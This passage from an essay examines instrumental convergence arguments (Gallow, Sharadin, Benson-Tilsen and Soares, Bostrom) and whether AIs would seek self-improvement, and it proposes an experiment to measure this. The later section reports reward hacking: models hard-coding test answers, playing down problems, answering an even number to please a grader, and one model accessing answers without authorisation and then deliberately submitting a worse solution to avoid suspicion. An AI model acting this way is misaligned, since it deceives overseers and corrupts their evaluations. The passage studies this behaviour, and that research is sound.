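The second tendency could favour better technology. A new factory might let Sia do things she could not do before. Better judgment would only help her choose between things she can already do, and Gallow assumes that she chooses perfectly from the start. So in his model she could have a reason to build a factory but no reason to improve her judgment. A real AI chooses imperfectly and might have good reason to want both.

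Gallow's result about two options is also compatible with a good deal of convergence. Suppose Sia has ten possible plans, eight of which begin with an improvement in technology, and each is equally likely to be her favourite. Given any two of the plans, she is equally likely to prefer either, but there is an 80% chance that her favourite begins with the improvement. How far this applies to real AIs depends on how many plans an improvement makes possible and on whether their desires are anything like random. Gallow accepts that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside.

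In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The obvious answer, that the action makes success more likely, requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin gives the example of Artie, an academic who has a 95% chance of tenure with regular publications, 75% with occasional ones and 0.1% with none. Artie will probably publish regularly, so the overall chance beforehand is about 91%. Against that baseline, publishing occasionally seems to work against Artie's goal, even though it is much better than publishing nothing.

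Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative, because an agent has a reason to do one thing rather than another. Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none, but this isn't alarming if it could also acquire a moderate amount. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is just as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

Sharadin applies this mainly to resources, but it seems to weaken both goals here in the same way. An AI that wants to count the grains of sand on one island may have a reason to prefer a better chip to its present one, but no reason to prefer a perfect chip to an adequate one. Bostrom partly answers this with the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paper clips. It could keep using spare resources to check its count, as long as it had nothing better to do with them. Better chips would reduce the resources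 each check takes, though each extra check would be less useful than the one before.

If a faster kernel serves both cognitive enhancement and technological perfection, an AI doesn't have to choose between those goals. It can still choose between writing the kernel and training a new model, but that decision depends on the resources each option requires, the expected gains and the risk to the AI's goals, none of which depends on the label.

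Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, defend convergence with a mathematical model. An agent acts in a universe divided into regions, some of which it may not care about, and its resources determine what it can do in each. Suppose the agent could collect resources without any lasting loss in a region it is indifferent to. They prove that if those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best strategies involve acting in that region to get resources.

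In this model, technology can be a kind of resource, because an agent can turn some resources into others only if it has the right machine or technique. The model therefore handles technological perfection and resource acquisition the same way.

Cognitive enhancement hardly fits Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. The agent stands outside its universe and always finds the best strategy, so its thinking cannot improve. They suggest a workaround in which the agent can act only once every hundred turns until it acquires resources that represent computing power. A faster chip would then count as a resource. They call such workarounds "somewhat ad hoc" and propose studying agents with limited reasoning, which might also have convergent reasons to seek computing power or become more rational. Their proof supports the claim that an agent would seek useful technology, but it does not test whether an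 agent would want to think better.

### Ability and motive

The engineering work on chips, kernels and training methods doesn't show that any AI wants either goal. People chose the problems and defined success, even when Architect Labs had Qwen3 look for ways to optimise its own operations. These projects are good evidence of what AI systems can do when asked, but little evidence of what they would do otherwise.

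OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which models need stronger safeguards, also deals with ability. The April 2025 version defines AI self-improvement as the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The "Critical" level requires fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

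Neither level distinguishes chips from algorithms. A better kernel and a better training method both count to the extent that they speed up research, and a model can reach either level without wanting to improve itself. This makes sense for a company that wants to know how fast AI might advance, but the framework can't show which of Bostrom's goals, if either, a model is pursuing.

Evidence of motive has to come from what models do without being asked. Much of the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns models trying to score well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AIs as routinely taking unintended actions to do so, such as hard-coding expected test answers, training on the test set and playing down problems. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. The model noticed stray text suggesting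 that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. They also cite an Anthropic report in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution so that a perfect score would not arouse suspicion.

The users and developers had not asked for any of this, so these cases are some evidence of what the models were aiming at. But none of them involves a model trying to get a faster chip or retrain itself. A model that seeks high scores might also seek more computing power if it expected this to raise its score, which would be the kind of instrumental reasoning Bostrom describes.

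Researchers could test whether a model cares more about the quality of its answers than about efficiency by giving it a long task and access to a setting that would speed up its own inference, without mentioning the setting in the instructions. In one version of the experiment, the extra speed would give the model more time to think before a deadline. In the other, it would only save electricity. A model that regularly changed the setting in the first version and ignored it in the second would seem to care more about quality. If it changed the setting equally often in both, the experiment would give no reason to think the model treated the two goals differently.
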